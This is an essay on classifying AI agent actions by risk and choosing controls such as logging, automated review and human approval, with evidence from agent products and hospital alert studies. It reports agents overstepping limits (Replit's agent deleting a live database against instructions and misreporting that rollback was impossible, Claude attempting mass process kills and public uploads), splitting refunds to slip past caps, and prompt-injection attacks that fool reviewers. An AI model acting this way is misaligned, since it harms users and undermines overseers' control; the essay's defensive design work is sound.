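A tool's name is often not enough to tell what a call will do. Developers "push" code changes to a repository, where the code is stored. A push to the team's private repository is routine, but the same push to a public one may leak the company's code, and deleting it later doesn't remove copies that others have already made. Anthropic's automated check therefore looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. In another incident inside the company, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A rule based only on the report's contents would have treated the two attempts alike.

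An action's consequence can depend as much on the state of the system as on the action's destination. The command `git reset --hard` returns files to an earlier recorded version and discards any changes the developer hasn't recorded, which may amount to a day's work or nothing at all. The automated check now receives the repository's current status before a command like this runs, which shows what the agent is about to discard.

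Nobody can unsend an email once it has been delivered. The "undo" button in a mail program generally works by holding the message back for a few seconds. How much this matters depends on what the message contains and how many people receive it. If the retailer's agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date, a second email corrects most of the harm, but it can't reverse the disclosure if the agent sends her someone else's address. The retailer therefore can't give its email tool a single class. A draft can stay in class A, an ordinary message to one customer belongs in C, and a message to the whole mailing list belongs in D.

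Reading private data changes nothing, but whatever the agent reads enters its context window and can turn up in a later email or a call to an outside service. A scheme that sorts actions only by what they change would miss this risk and put all reading in class A. Yan deals with this by recording the sensitivity of the data separately from the type of action, so reading a bank record counts both as a read and as access to financial data. The retailer should check whose record it is and how many records there are. Opening the order a customer is asking about is routine, but opening another customer's order needs a reason, and exporting 10,000 orders should go into class D even if the file stays inside the company.

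### Whether a deletion can really be undone

The retailer might put deletions in class B because it has a backup. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not recover the data. Lemkin tried it anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that such a deletion should never be possible, that backups existed, and that the company was starting to separate development databases from live ones.

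The agent had said the data was unrecoverable, and the owner discovered otherwise only by trying to recover it. The mistake could still have done damage, since someone who thinks the data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand. Wrongly believing that data is recoverable is worse. If everyone believes that a backup works and it doesn't, the deletion sits in class B, the agent carries it out without asking, and people discover the error when somebody needs the data.

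An action should therefore count as reversible only if a test has shown that it can be reversed. For deletions, the retailer can restore last night's backup to a separate machine, count the records, and time the restore. The test also shows what the backup leaves out. If the backup runs at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the orders table at 5 p.m., a perfect restore still loses 15 hours of orders. If the agent's credentials also allow it to delete the backup, the backup shouldn't count. Until the retailer has run the test, deletions belong in class D.

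A member of the expert panel in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* thought the severity rating should go up when a drug has an easy alternative, because people then accept less risk. The same reasoning applies to an agent that deletes old tickets when it could archive them. Replacing the delete tool with an archive tool is probably better than raising the rating, since an agent that can only archive doesn't need a gate on deletion.

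### Running totals

A refund of up to £200 is a class C action. An agent that makes six refunds of £190 on one order has paid out £1,140 without proposing a class D action. This can happen without any bad intention. For example, if a reviewer refuses a £240 refund, the agent might look for another way to satisfy the customer and make two refunds of £120. Huang and Zhou describe such actions as "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

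The software can prevent this by adding each call to a running total of what the agent has already done and classifying the call by that total. Similar calls to the retailer's refund tool can then fall into different classes.

| Refund proposed | What the software finds | Class |
|---|---|---|
| £140 to the card used for the order | No other refund to this customer this month | C |
| £140 to the card used for the order | £120 already refunded this month, so the total would be £260 | D |
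| £140 to a different card | The money could go to a stranger | D |
| £15 to the card used for the order | The 2,000th such refund today, £30,000 in all | D |

The last case needs a limit on the agent's total refunds, because no single customer received much. A wrong price on the website could easily cause many small refunds like these. Once the agent's daily total passes the limit, the retailer should probably pause all refunds and ask the reviewer one question about the pattern. Sending each further £15 refund as a separate request would make the pattern harder to see.

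If two refunds of £150 arrive in the same second, the software would check each against an earlier total of zero. To avoid this, it has to add each refund to the total as soon as the agent proposes it, before checking the next one, and subtract it if the refund doesn't go ahead.

A command's class has to depend on how many machines it reaches, as well as on the money involved. Killing one stuck process is ordinary maintenance, but in a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

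### Using a model to label the tools

A retailer with 30 tools can score them by hand. For larger collections, Yan tested whether a language model could do part of the work. The test began with 538 tools from 36 MCP servers, which are programs that offer a service's tools to agents. Each tool gets labels on three dimensions. Action type describes what the tool can do, such as read, delete, send, spend or control something in the physical world, and one tool can have several of these labels. Data sensitivity marks health, identity, financial, location and personal-communication data. Externality marks whether the action affects only the user's environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

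Yan reduced these to four categories for users: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Participants in Yan's user study could set a rule for each category without knowing technical names. But the categories don't account for how large a loss is or how long it takes someone to notice it, so a £5 purchase and a £5,000 purchase fall under the same rule.

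Three people independently labelled 120 of the tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 to 0.89 on scales where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model then labelled the same tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. Yan used 20 tools to refine the model's instructions and kept 100 for the test. On those 100, the model agreed with people on the main action for 90% of tools but got the complete set of action labels right for only 69%.

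Across all 120 tools, the model found the right main action for 90% and the complete set of labels for 72.5%. Simpler methods did worse. Matching keywords in the name and description found the right main action for 78% and the complete set for 43%. The complete-set figure matters for a gate because the 90% counts a tool as correct even if secondary labels are missing. Suppose a tool cancels an order and also refunds it. If the model labels it "modify" but not "spend", it has found the main action, but the user's rule about spending will never apply to that tool.

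Yan then simulated a rule that blocked every tool of a given type. Using the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Blocking a harmless tool leads to an unnecessary prompt, but missing a dangerous one may let an action go ahead with no control. That is a good reason to put uncertain cases in the stricter class.

In Yan's simulation, having the software ask the user about every tool for which the model reported low confidence helped only a little. The share that could pass without review fell from 14% to 11%, while the share of unnecessary prompts rose from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, and the model made the remaining errors with high confidence. In a separate check, Yan had the model label 10 difficult tools 10 times each, and the action labels for 5 of them changed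 between runs. Most of those 5 got lower confidence scores, but some stayed above the threshold.

The strict rule also adds to reviewers' workload. If the retailer's software couldn't reliably label 5% of the 900 daily actions in classes A and B and sent them all for approval, reviewers would get 45 more requests a day on top of the existing 98. When a label is uncertain, the software should therefore hold the action and also prompt someone to settle the label, so that the same uncertainty doesn't hold up similar actions later.

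Confident errors need a check that doesn't rely on the model's confidence. People can label at least the tools that can spend, send or delete. They can also run each tool in a test environment and look at what changed, which would catch a misleading description. Yan's labellers didn't run the tools, so even perfect agreement with them wouldn't prove that a tool does what its description says. Tools that can do almost anything remain a problem because the model's labels don't account for a call's arguments. A tool that runs any database command gets the same label whether it counts orders or deletes them. The retailer can split it into a read-only tool and a tool that writes, with different credentials.

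### What tiered warnings changed in hospitals

Industrial plants rank their alarms by priority in the hope that operators will attend to the important ones. Much of the evidence on whether ranking changes what people do comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs interact badly. The doctor can accept the warning, usually by cancelling one of the drugs, or override it.

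*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) analysed 71,350 warnings from two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for interactions. One centre presented warnings differently according to severity, and the other presented them all in the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the warnings at the first centre and 10% at the second. For the most severe interactions, they accepted 100% at the first and 34% at the second.

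The 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure attention, because the tiered hospital's software blocked doctors from ordering both drugs and they could not override the warning. The result for moderately severe warnings is more informative because doctors could override those, and they accepted 29% at the tiered hospital compared with 10% at the other. But two hospitals can differ in many ways besides their software. A presentation slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the tiered hospital interrupted doctors less often and so tired them less.

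A later change in the opposite direction helps separate these explanations. In 2015 Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced a strongly tiered system with a commercial one. The old system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, required a reason for overriding moderate warnings, and showed minor warnings as a line of text. The new system interrupted the doctor for all three levels and distinguished them only by colour, icon and label. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) found that acceptance of medium-severity warnings fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Acceptance of the most severe warnings fell from 100%, which the old system had enforced, to 8.4%.

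The new system also warned about many more pairs of drugs, some of them trivial, but that can't fully explain why doctors accepted fewer warnings. Even for the same interaction, ciprofloxacin with warfarin, acceptance fell from 31.7% under the old system to 17.9% under the new one. Interruptions had risen from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. When the hospital later hid the least severe warnings, interruptions fell by half, but acceptance rose only from 6.9% to 9.2% for medium-severity warnings and from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe. Fatigue from the number of warnings therefore seems to explain only a small part of the fall, unless doctors who had stopped trusting the warnings needed more time to trust them again.

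Wright and colleagues think the loss of tiering probably mattered most. Their evidence can't establish that, because the new system also showed warnings later in the ordering process, grouped them, and let doctors override the whole group with one click. They also say Paterno and colleagues reported what happened when one system added tiers, but that study compared two hospitals over the same year.

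Another hospital, Johns Hopkins Bayview in Baltimore, removed intermediate-severity drug interaction warnings without changing how the rest looked, and this achieved little. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that the acceptance rate for interaction warnings rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, counting only orders that triggered a single warning. The earlier figure included both intermediate and severe warnings, so doctors may not have become more responsive to the severe ones. The number of accepted warnings fell from 398 to 175 in five months, and some of those lost may have been useful.

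The strongest study is *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, a randomised trial by Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues in nine intensive care units. The software warned doctors only about drug combinations that carried a high risk in intensive care. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. The trial measured what happened to patients, whereas the other studies counted clicks, which can mislead because overriding a warning may be the right decision. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction warnings, and 84% of those overrides appear appropriate because the warnings are minor.

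None of these studies involved agents, and a doctor who overrides a warning is defending her own decision, while a reviewer judges someone else's. Still, adding a red label to a request without changing anything else probably wouldn't help the retailer much. In the hospitals where tiers seemed to work, the software behaved differently at each level.

### The retailer's 1,000 actions

With the scores, the limits and the running totals in place, the retailer can sort a typical day.

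| Class | Actions a day | What they are | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 450 look-ups of the customer's own order, 250 draft replies | Nothing changes, and nothing leaves the retailer's systems |
| B | 200 | 120 ticket labels, 50 internal notes, 30 stock reservations | Staff can undo each one in minutes and notice most errors the same day |
| C | 80 | 50 refunds of up to £200, 20 emails to one customer, 10 order cancellations | The effect reaches one customer and is hard to undo, but the loss is limited |
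| D | 18 | 9 refunds that exceed £200 or a running total, 4 account deletions, 3 emails to many customers, 2 exports of customer records | The loss is large, many people are affected, or nobody can undo it |
| E | 2 | 1 attempt to send card details outside the firm, 1 attempt to change the agent's own permissions | No customer's request could justify it |

Several of these placements depend on conditions that the software has to check each time. A stock reservation is in class B only until the warehouse ships the item. A draft stays in class A only if no other program sends drafts automatically. Cancelling an order is in class C, although it looks like an internal change, because the last coat in that size may sell before anyone notices the mistake.

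The £200 limit applies to each refund, so it doesn't cap how much the retailer can lose on these refunds in a day. If all 50 refunds were wrong and close to the limit, the retailer would lose nearly £10,000. A daily cap of £4,000 would stop the agent well before that, and the retailer can base the cap on what it refunds on an ordinary day.

Classes also need an owner who updates them when the facts change. A supplier may raise the maximum refund, or a private repository may become public. If a restore test fails, every deletion that relied on the backup should move to class D the same day.

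## Choosing a control for each class of action

Once the retailer has sorted its actions, it has to decide how its software will handle each class, and asking a person is only one option.

### From logging to refusal

| Control | What it stops | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow and log | Nothing at the time, but staff can trace an error later | Storage | Nobody reads the log, or nobody can undo the effect |
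| Allow and sample later | Errors that keep repeating | A few reviews a day | The error is rare, or the harm is permanent |
| Delay with an undo window | Errors that someone notices in time | A wait on every action | Nobody is watching |
| Automated review | Actions that a rule or model recognises as bad | Seconds, and some wrongly blocked actions | The danger doesn't appear in what the check reads |
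| One person's approval | Bad actions that the reviewer recognises | Minutes of paid time, and a queue | The reviewer is tired, rushed or badly informed |
| Two people's approval | Some of the mistakes that one person makes alone | Twice the time and a longer wait | Each person relies on the other |
| Refusal | Every action of that kind | The legitimate cases | The agent reaches the same effect through another tool |

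Sampling is useful for detecting faults that repeat. If someone checks 4 random actions from the retailer's 200 class B actions each day, any single wrong label has a 2% chance of being in the sample. If an update makes 5% of class B actions wrong, the sample has a 94% chance of including at least one of them within two weeks. By then staff may have 140 actions to correct, so sampling only suits actions that are easy to correct.

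An undo window resembles an approval gate, except that the action goes ahead unless someone objects. Yan suggests a short countdown of this kind for reversible actions. The countdown helps only if someone has a reason to check the action before time runs out. Hardly anyone would spot a wrong refund before the retailer's midnight payment run, but a customer will probably read a message saying that the shop will cancel her order in an hour unless she clicks a link.

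A second approver should catch some of what the first one misses. If two people each stop half of the bad requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop 75%. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because both read the same screen and each may assume the other has looked properly. Searching in pairs didn't raise detection in the visual-search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. The second person should at least decide without seeing the first person's answer.

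Automatically refusing an action doesn't depend on anyone's attention, provided that nobody can persuade the software to allow it. Claude Code's automated review has a category of "hard denies", such as sending code or passwords to outside services. According to Anthropic, a user who wants such an action has to leave the automated mode or run the command herself. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block commands that delete a folder and everything in it. A refusal rule can easily be too broad. If the retailer banned every email that contains a postcode, its agent couldn't confirm a delivery address.

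### Making the action milder first

It is often easier to change an action than to guard it. With soft deletion, for example, the delete tool only hides a record, and a separate program that the agent can't reach erases it 30 days later. Staff can restore a hidden account in a minute, so the deletion's reversibility score falls from 3 to perhaps 1. But the highest of the six scores decides the class, so the deletion stays in class D if any other score is still 3. Thirty days is too short if nobody would miss the records of a fraud claim until next year's audit. The retailer could have the separate program check for open claims before it erases anything, but the retailer would still have to meet any legal deadline for erasing a customer's data.

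A spending cap limits the total loss but doesn't make payments easier to reverse. The £4,000 daily cap on refunds stops a run of wrong payments once the day's refunds reach that amount. The payment system, not the agent's instructions, has to enforce the cap.

Narrow permissions remove the dangerous versions of an action. If the refund tool can pay only the card used for the order, the agent can't send money to a stranger and no reviewer has to watch for it. When too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, recommends fixing the agent's permissions before teaching the reviewer to approve those actions. It also recommends rules for precise commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, over a rule that covers every command starting with "python".

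Staging lets the agent work on a copy, and the real files change only when someone accepts the result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a staging system called YoloFS, which shows a coding agent a summary of its changes after each command so that it can undo mistakes. In 102 of the tasks, a tool that the user asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote a file that the user needed. Without any safeguard, 71.6% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% under staging, though the comparison is rough because the two ran in different agent software. In 36 runs under staging, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those runs ended in harm.

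Staging did no better than having no safeguard when tested on SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request leads to harm if the agent carries it out naively. The rates were 21.2% with staging and 19.7% with no safeguard. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can take back a password after the agent has sent it.

The paper's own system, Caper, addresses both gaps by running each command in a sealed environment without network access and having a separate model read a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. With Caper, harm fell to 7.8% on the tasks with hidden damage and 6.7% on SABER. The report matters because the same command can be safe in one case and dangerous in another. For example, `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file that isn't visible in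 the command.

Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless version with the same request and command. A model that read only the conversation and the command blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, while Caper blocked 1.0%. The model still blocked 61.8% when it had to predict the effects from the command and the files the command referred to. So observing what an action does can reduce wrongly blocked actions as well as harm, at least where a trial run is possible. The retailer could try out a bulk change on a copy of its own stock records, but it can't try out a refund on a copy of the banking system.

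### When a request is worth a person's time

Some actions stay risky however the retailer redesigns them. A review saves money only when the action is bad and the reviewer stops it, so the average saving is the chance that the action is bad (p), times the loss (L), times the detection rate (d). Against this stand the reviewer's time (r), the cost of making everyone wait (w), and the cost of wrongly refusing acceptable actions. That last cost is the share of actions that are acceptable (1 − p), times the false rejection rate (f), times the cost of one wrong refusal (k). Asking a person pays when

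p × L × d > r + w + (1 − p) × f × k

Suppose reviewing time costs £30 an hour, or 50p a minute. A class C request takes two minutes to review and a class D request takes six. All the figures are illustrative except the last detection rate, which comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

| Request | Chance it is bad | Loss | Detection rate | Average saving | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
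| Any class C action | 0.5% | £100 | 50% | £0.25 | £1 |
| Class C action that an automated check finds doubtful | 3% | £100 | 50% | £1.50 | £1 |
| Class D action | 1% | £5,000 | 50% | £25 | £3 |
| Class D action, reviewer as weak as the testers | 1% | £5,000 | 13.6% | £6.80 | £3 |

Reviewing every class C action would cost four times what it saves. An automated check changes this result by raising the share of bad actions among those the reviewer sees. At a rate of 0.5%, the 80 daily class C actions include 0.4 bad ones. If the check sends 12 of the 80 to the reviewer and 3% of those are bad, the 12 include 0.36 bad ones. The example therefore assumes that the check finds 90% of the bad actions, which the retailer would have to test.

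The margin in class C is small. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 1 acceptable refund in 20 and each mistake costs £5 in repeated work and lost goodwill, that takes 24p from the 50p left after reviewing time. The reviewer must also catch at least 33% of bad actions just to cover the cost of their time, and one as weak as the testers would save only 41p. The margin in class D is much wider, since a reviewer who stops 6% of the bad actions covers the £3.

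The retailer can use the same rule to decide whether to add a second approver. In class D, a first reviewer with a 50% detection rate leaves an average loss of £25 per action. A second reviewer who costs another £3 must stop at least 12% of what the first one missed to cover that cost. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second would stop half. But in Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped about 5% of the commands that the automated check had missed. At that rate, a second reviewer would save £1.25 per action, less than the £3 cost. The retailer therefore needs to measure how often its reviewers miss the same things before it pays for two.

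The rule does not apply when the law requires a person to make the decision, whatever the review costs. When it does apply, the loss must include what other people lose. Closing an account by mistake might cost the retailer £20 in future sales, while the customer loses her order history and access to a refund. Some of her losses, such as the right to have a person consider her case, cannot sensibly be priced.

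The rule is unreliable for catastrophic losses. Suppose a wrong export of customer records could cost £5 million and close the business. If the chance is 1 in a million per export, a reviewer who stops half of the bad exports saves an average of £2.50 per export, which is too little to justify the review under the rule. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the reviewer saves £250. With two exports a day, the retailer would need many years of records to tell these cases apart, so the answer would depend on a guess. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that the firm can't survive. For actions like this, the retailer should require approval or remove the action, without trying to calculate the saving.

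### What happened when users wrote their own rules

A standing rule takes less effort than repeated reviews because the person decides only once. Yan tested whether such rules also protect people, in a preregistered study of 113 US residents who don't work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

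One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the group, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories before the day began.

| | Approve every action | Model passes some on | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
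| Prompts during the day | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (plausible range 8 to 32). They also blocked about 14 points less than the group with the model, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time compared with requiring approval for every action, but they might save more over weeks of use, since people write each rule only once.

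The rules protected people so little because most of them only required the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Before the simulated day, participants had also said how they would want an assistant to handle some of the same actions, and had answered "never" for 56 overreach actions that later required their approval under an "ask" rule. They approved 24 of those 56.

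People who wrote rules approved 67% of the overreach actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% in the group prompted about every action. It isn't clear why. Part of the gap may arise because anyone with a "never" rule for a category saw no prompts for it. Writing a rule may also have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

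The study has some weaknesses. Yan first assigned people at random, then put all later recruits in the standing-rules group to enlarge it. The gap was 25 points in the original random sample, so the later recruitment doesn't seem to have created the result, though that sample had only 16 people in the standing-rules group. The day was also short and scripted, and nobody's own money or data was at stake.

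Two features of the task affect how well the 59.6% applies elsewhere. More than a third of the actions were overreach, far more than a reviewer would normally see, and people catch a larger share of bad cases when they are common. On the other hand, "overreach" meant any action outside the assigned task, harmful or not. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed the call. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of overreach.

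The retailer should therefore use standing rules where it is willing to commit to a decision in advance, as it is for classes A and E. A rule of "ask" is an approval gate and has the same drawbacks. Yan proposes that software look for patterns in a user's answers and suggest a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient but still asking about new ones.

### How automated review decides

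In an automated review, a model usually checks only a fraction of an agent's actions. In an earlier version of Claude Code, according to Anthropic, fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project, where version control made the edits easy to undo. Most other actions, including shell commands, went to the model. A fast first pass output only "block" or "allow" and leaned towards blocking. A slower second pass re-checked whatever the first had flagged.

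The second pass reduces interruptions but lets more overreach through. In Anthropic's tests, the first pass alone stopped 8.5% of acceptable actions and missed 6.6% of real overreach. Both passes together stopped only 0.4% of acceptable actions but missed 17% of the overreach. The retailer's plan for class C is similar to a fast first pass followed by a person instead of a second pass. Its check would flag about 15% of acceptable actions and catch 90% of bad ones. Those rates are in the same range as Anthropic's first pass, though Anthropic tested on coding.

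The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the model to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls because they may contain planted instructions. Without these, the model lacks some context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the model can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

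In Codex, by contrast, routine actions run without review inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the agent can use. When an action needs to go beyond those limits, a second agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI says this reviewing agent sees the main agent's messages to the user and its tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and that it can look things up but rarely does. The extra context might help it judge a request, but Anthropic found that its own check became worse at catching overreach when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results.

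In both products, a refusal goes back to the agent, which can look for a safer way or ask the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is present, it ends the session instead. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can then approve one refused action for one retry, but the reviewing agent reviews the retry too and can still refuse it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that the reviewing agent may allow even a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorised it.

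Having the agent look for another way to finish a task works well in coding, where there are usually several. It works less well for refunds, because a safer alternative doesn't help a customer who is owed £140. The retailer's check should therefore pass doubtful class C actions straight to a person.

### How good the evidence for automated review is

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how Codex's auto-review performed inside OpenAI. In an illustrative 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted users for each of the other 720. The reviewing agent instead approved 713 and refused 7. After those refusals, the main agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

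Those figures measure convenience. The review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves, but users who approve almost everything are a poor standard of safety. It refused 90.3% of the overreach in the safety tests, which used artificial cases. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the review into approving commands, and that it does not detect harm the agent does inside the sandbox.

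Anthropic compared real sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under automated review. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic counted only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. If each mode produced 60 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 automated ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4% even though the two modes did equal harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, or how many there were in all. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The comparison is consistent with automated review being safer, but also with several other explanations.

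Two outside organisations tested Claude Code's automated review under arrangements with Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks, and the review's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, 10 times each, in which text from a website or tool was designed to hijack the agent. No attack succeeded against three Claude models under automated review, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded without any review. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test is weak evidence of how well the review works. With an OpenAI model in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% under automated review. Full access also removes the sandbox, which may account for part of this larger difference.

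Claude Code's automated review did less well in the more independent test, the Caper study by Wu and colleagues. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the SABER tasks with the review and 19.7% without any review. In the tasks with hidden damage, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. When the researchers replaced the built-in check with Caper and kept the same agent and reviewing model, harm fell to 10.0% in the SABER tasks and 6.9% in those with hidden damage. But they used other companies' models for both the agent and the check, so these are not the rates a Claude Code user would see. They were also comparing a rival with their own system, on tasks that included damage no command revealed. I still take the weakness seriously, because a check that reads only commands can't determine what a script will do, whichever model it uses.

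Almost all of this evidence comes from coding. In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced automated review as the default in most Claude apps for individual and team plans, and noted that its published data covers only Claude Code. A retailer has even less evidence about refunds and should test its check on its own past cases.

### Where a person should still approve

The argument for replacing routine prompts is that they often fail to protect users. Paid testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, and many users avoid prompts by allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command that begins with "python". A mediocre check that stays on may protect such users better than prompts they have switched off. It also saves time, as Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions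 with such a check than under the previous default.

One reason to have people approve high-stakes actions is that automated review can misjudge what a user has authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the model took that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user can quickly settle such doubts because she knows what she meant. A model may also repeat the same misreading in every similar case, whereas a company's reviewers differ in their judgment.

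Anthropic's experiment tested people answering a stream of routine prompts, so it isn't evidence against this kind of review. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes production changes, and the customers in Vorwerck's article do something similar. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a software company, checks every call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health stops the software from approving messages to other people. These limits are more significant because Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product.

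A detection rate of only 6% would justify the reviewer's time in class D, even though most requests there are acceptable and a careful person could still miss a rare disaster. In class C, no reviewer could plausibly detect enough to justify reading every request. The retailer can also run the automated check on class D, as long as the check's approval never replaces the person's.

### The retailer's controls

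| Class | Actions a day | Control | Human reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | Allow and log | 0 |
| B | 200 | Allow, keep a tested way to undo, sample 4 later | 4 |
| C | 80 | Automated review allows 68 and passes on 12 | 12 |
| D | 18 | One person approves each action | 18 |
| E | 2 | Software refuses | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 34 |

The retailer's reviewer started with 98 requests a day and now has 34 reviews, 30 of which hold up an action. Most of the reduction comes from class C, with little loss of safety. If a person reviewed all 80 actions and stopped half of the bad ones, mistakes would cost £20 a day and the reviewer's time would cost £80. With the check and 12 reviews, mistakes cost £22 and reviewing costs £12. Yan's study modestly supports the 50% detection rate assumed here, because participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach that the model passed on to them.

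If the automated check stops working, class C actions should wait until it works again or go to a person. Refusals in class E need no reviewer, but the engineer who runs the agent should hear about them the same day, since an agent that tries to change its own permissions probably has a fault. The retailer should also monitor how many class C actions the check sends to reviewers. If that number grew from 12 to 30 a day with no more bad ones among them, only 1.2% would be bad. Each review would then save an average of 60p and take £1 of reviewer time, so the retailer would do better to improve the check than to add reviewers.

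## Placing approvals within a long task

The retailer's controls apply to single actions, but an agent may need dozens of actions to finish one task. Suppose 14 customers bought a £140 coat from a batch with weak seams, and 2 already have their money back. The retailer asks the agent to find the orders, work out who is still owed a refund, pay the 12 refunds and email the customers. The £1,680 payment run and the email to many customers are class D actions, so a person approves each. The retailer still has to decide whether someone should check the plan, the steps in between or the finished work.

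### What each kind of approval can catch

| Where a person decides | Errors this can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before work starts | A misunderstood goal, a missing step, a step nobody wanted | Wrong details that appear only when the agent acts |
| Every step | A wrong amount, recipient or file | Harm that builds up over several steps, and anything a tired reviewer overlooks |
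| Selected steps | The same errors, at the steps where they matter most | Errors between two checks, until the next check |
| The finished result | Faults that show in the whole | Faults with no visible sign, and harm that nobody can undo |

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct in the plan. If the agent plans to refund everyone who ever bought that coat, the reviewer can correct it in a sentence before the agent starts work. But the plan may contain only the line "pay the refunds", which doesn't show that the agent will later enter £1,400 instead of £140. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later call.

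People also miss flaws that are visible in the plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, about 87% trusted the sound ones to work, and about as many trusted the flawed ones. The flawed plans were for the riskier tasks, which should, if anything, have made people more careful. One flawed plan combined two actions in one step, and the agent then left out a transaction. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Participants who edited the sound plans made them slightly worse on average.

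Checking each step can catch mistakes that appear only once the agent starts work. In another of the six tasks, the plan was correct but the agent usually chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent worked alone, 6% of participants got the right result, compared with 23% when they could correct it at each step, so most still ended up with the wrong trip even with step-by-step checks.

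A step can also look harmless when the harm comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and later asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that the user has forbidden this.

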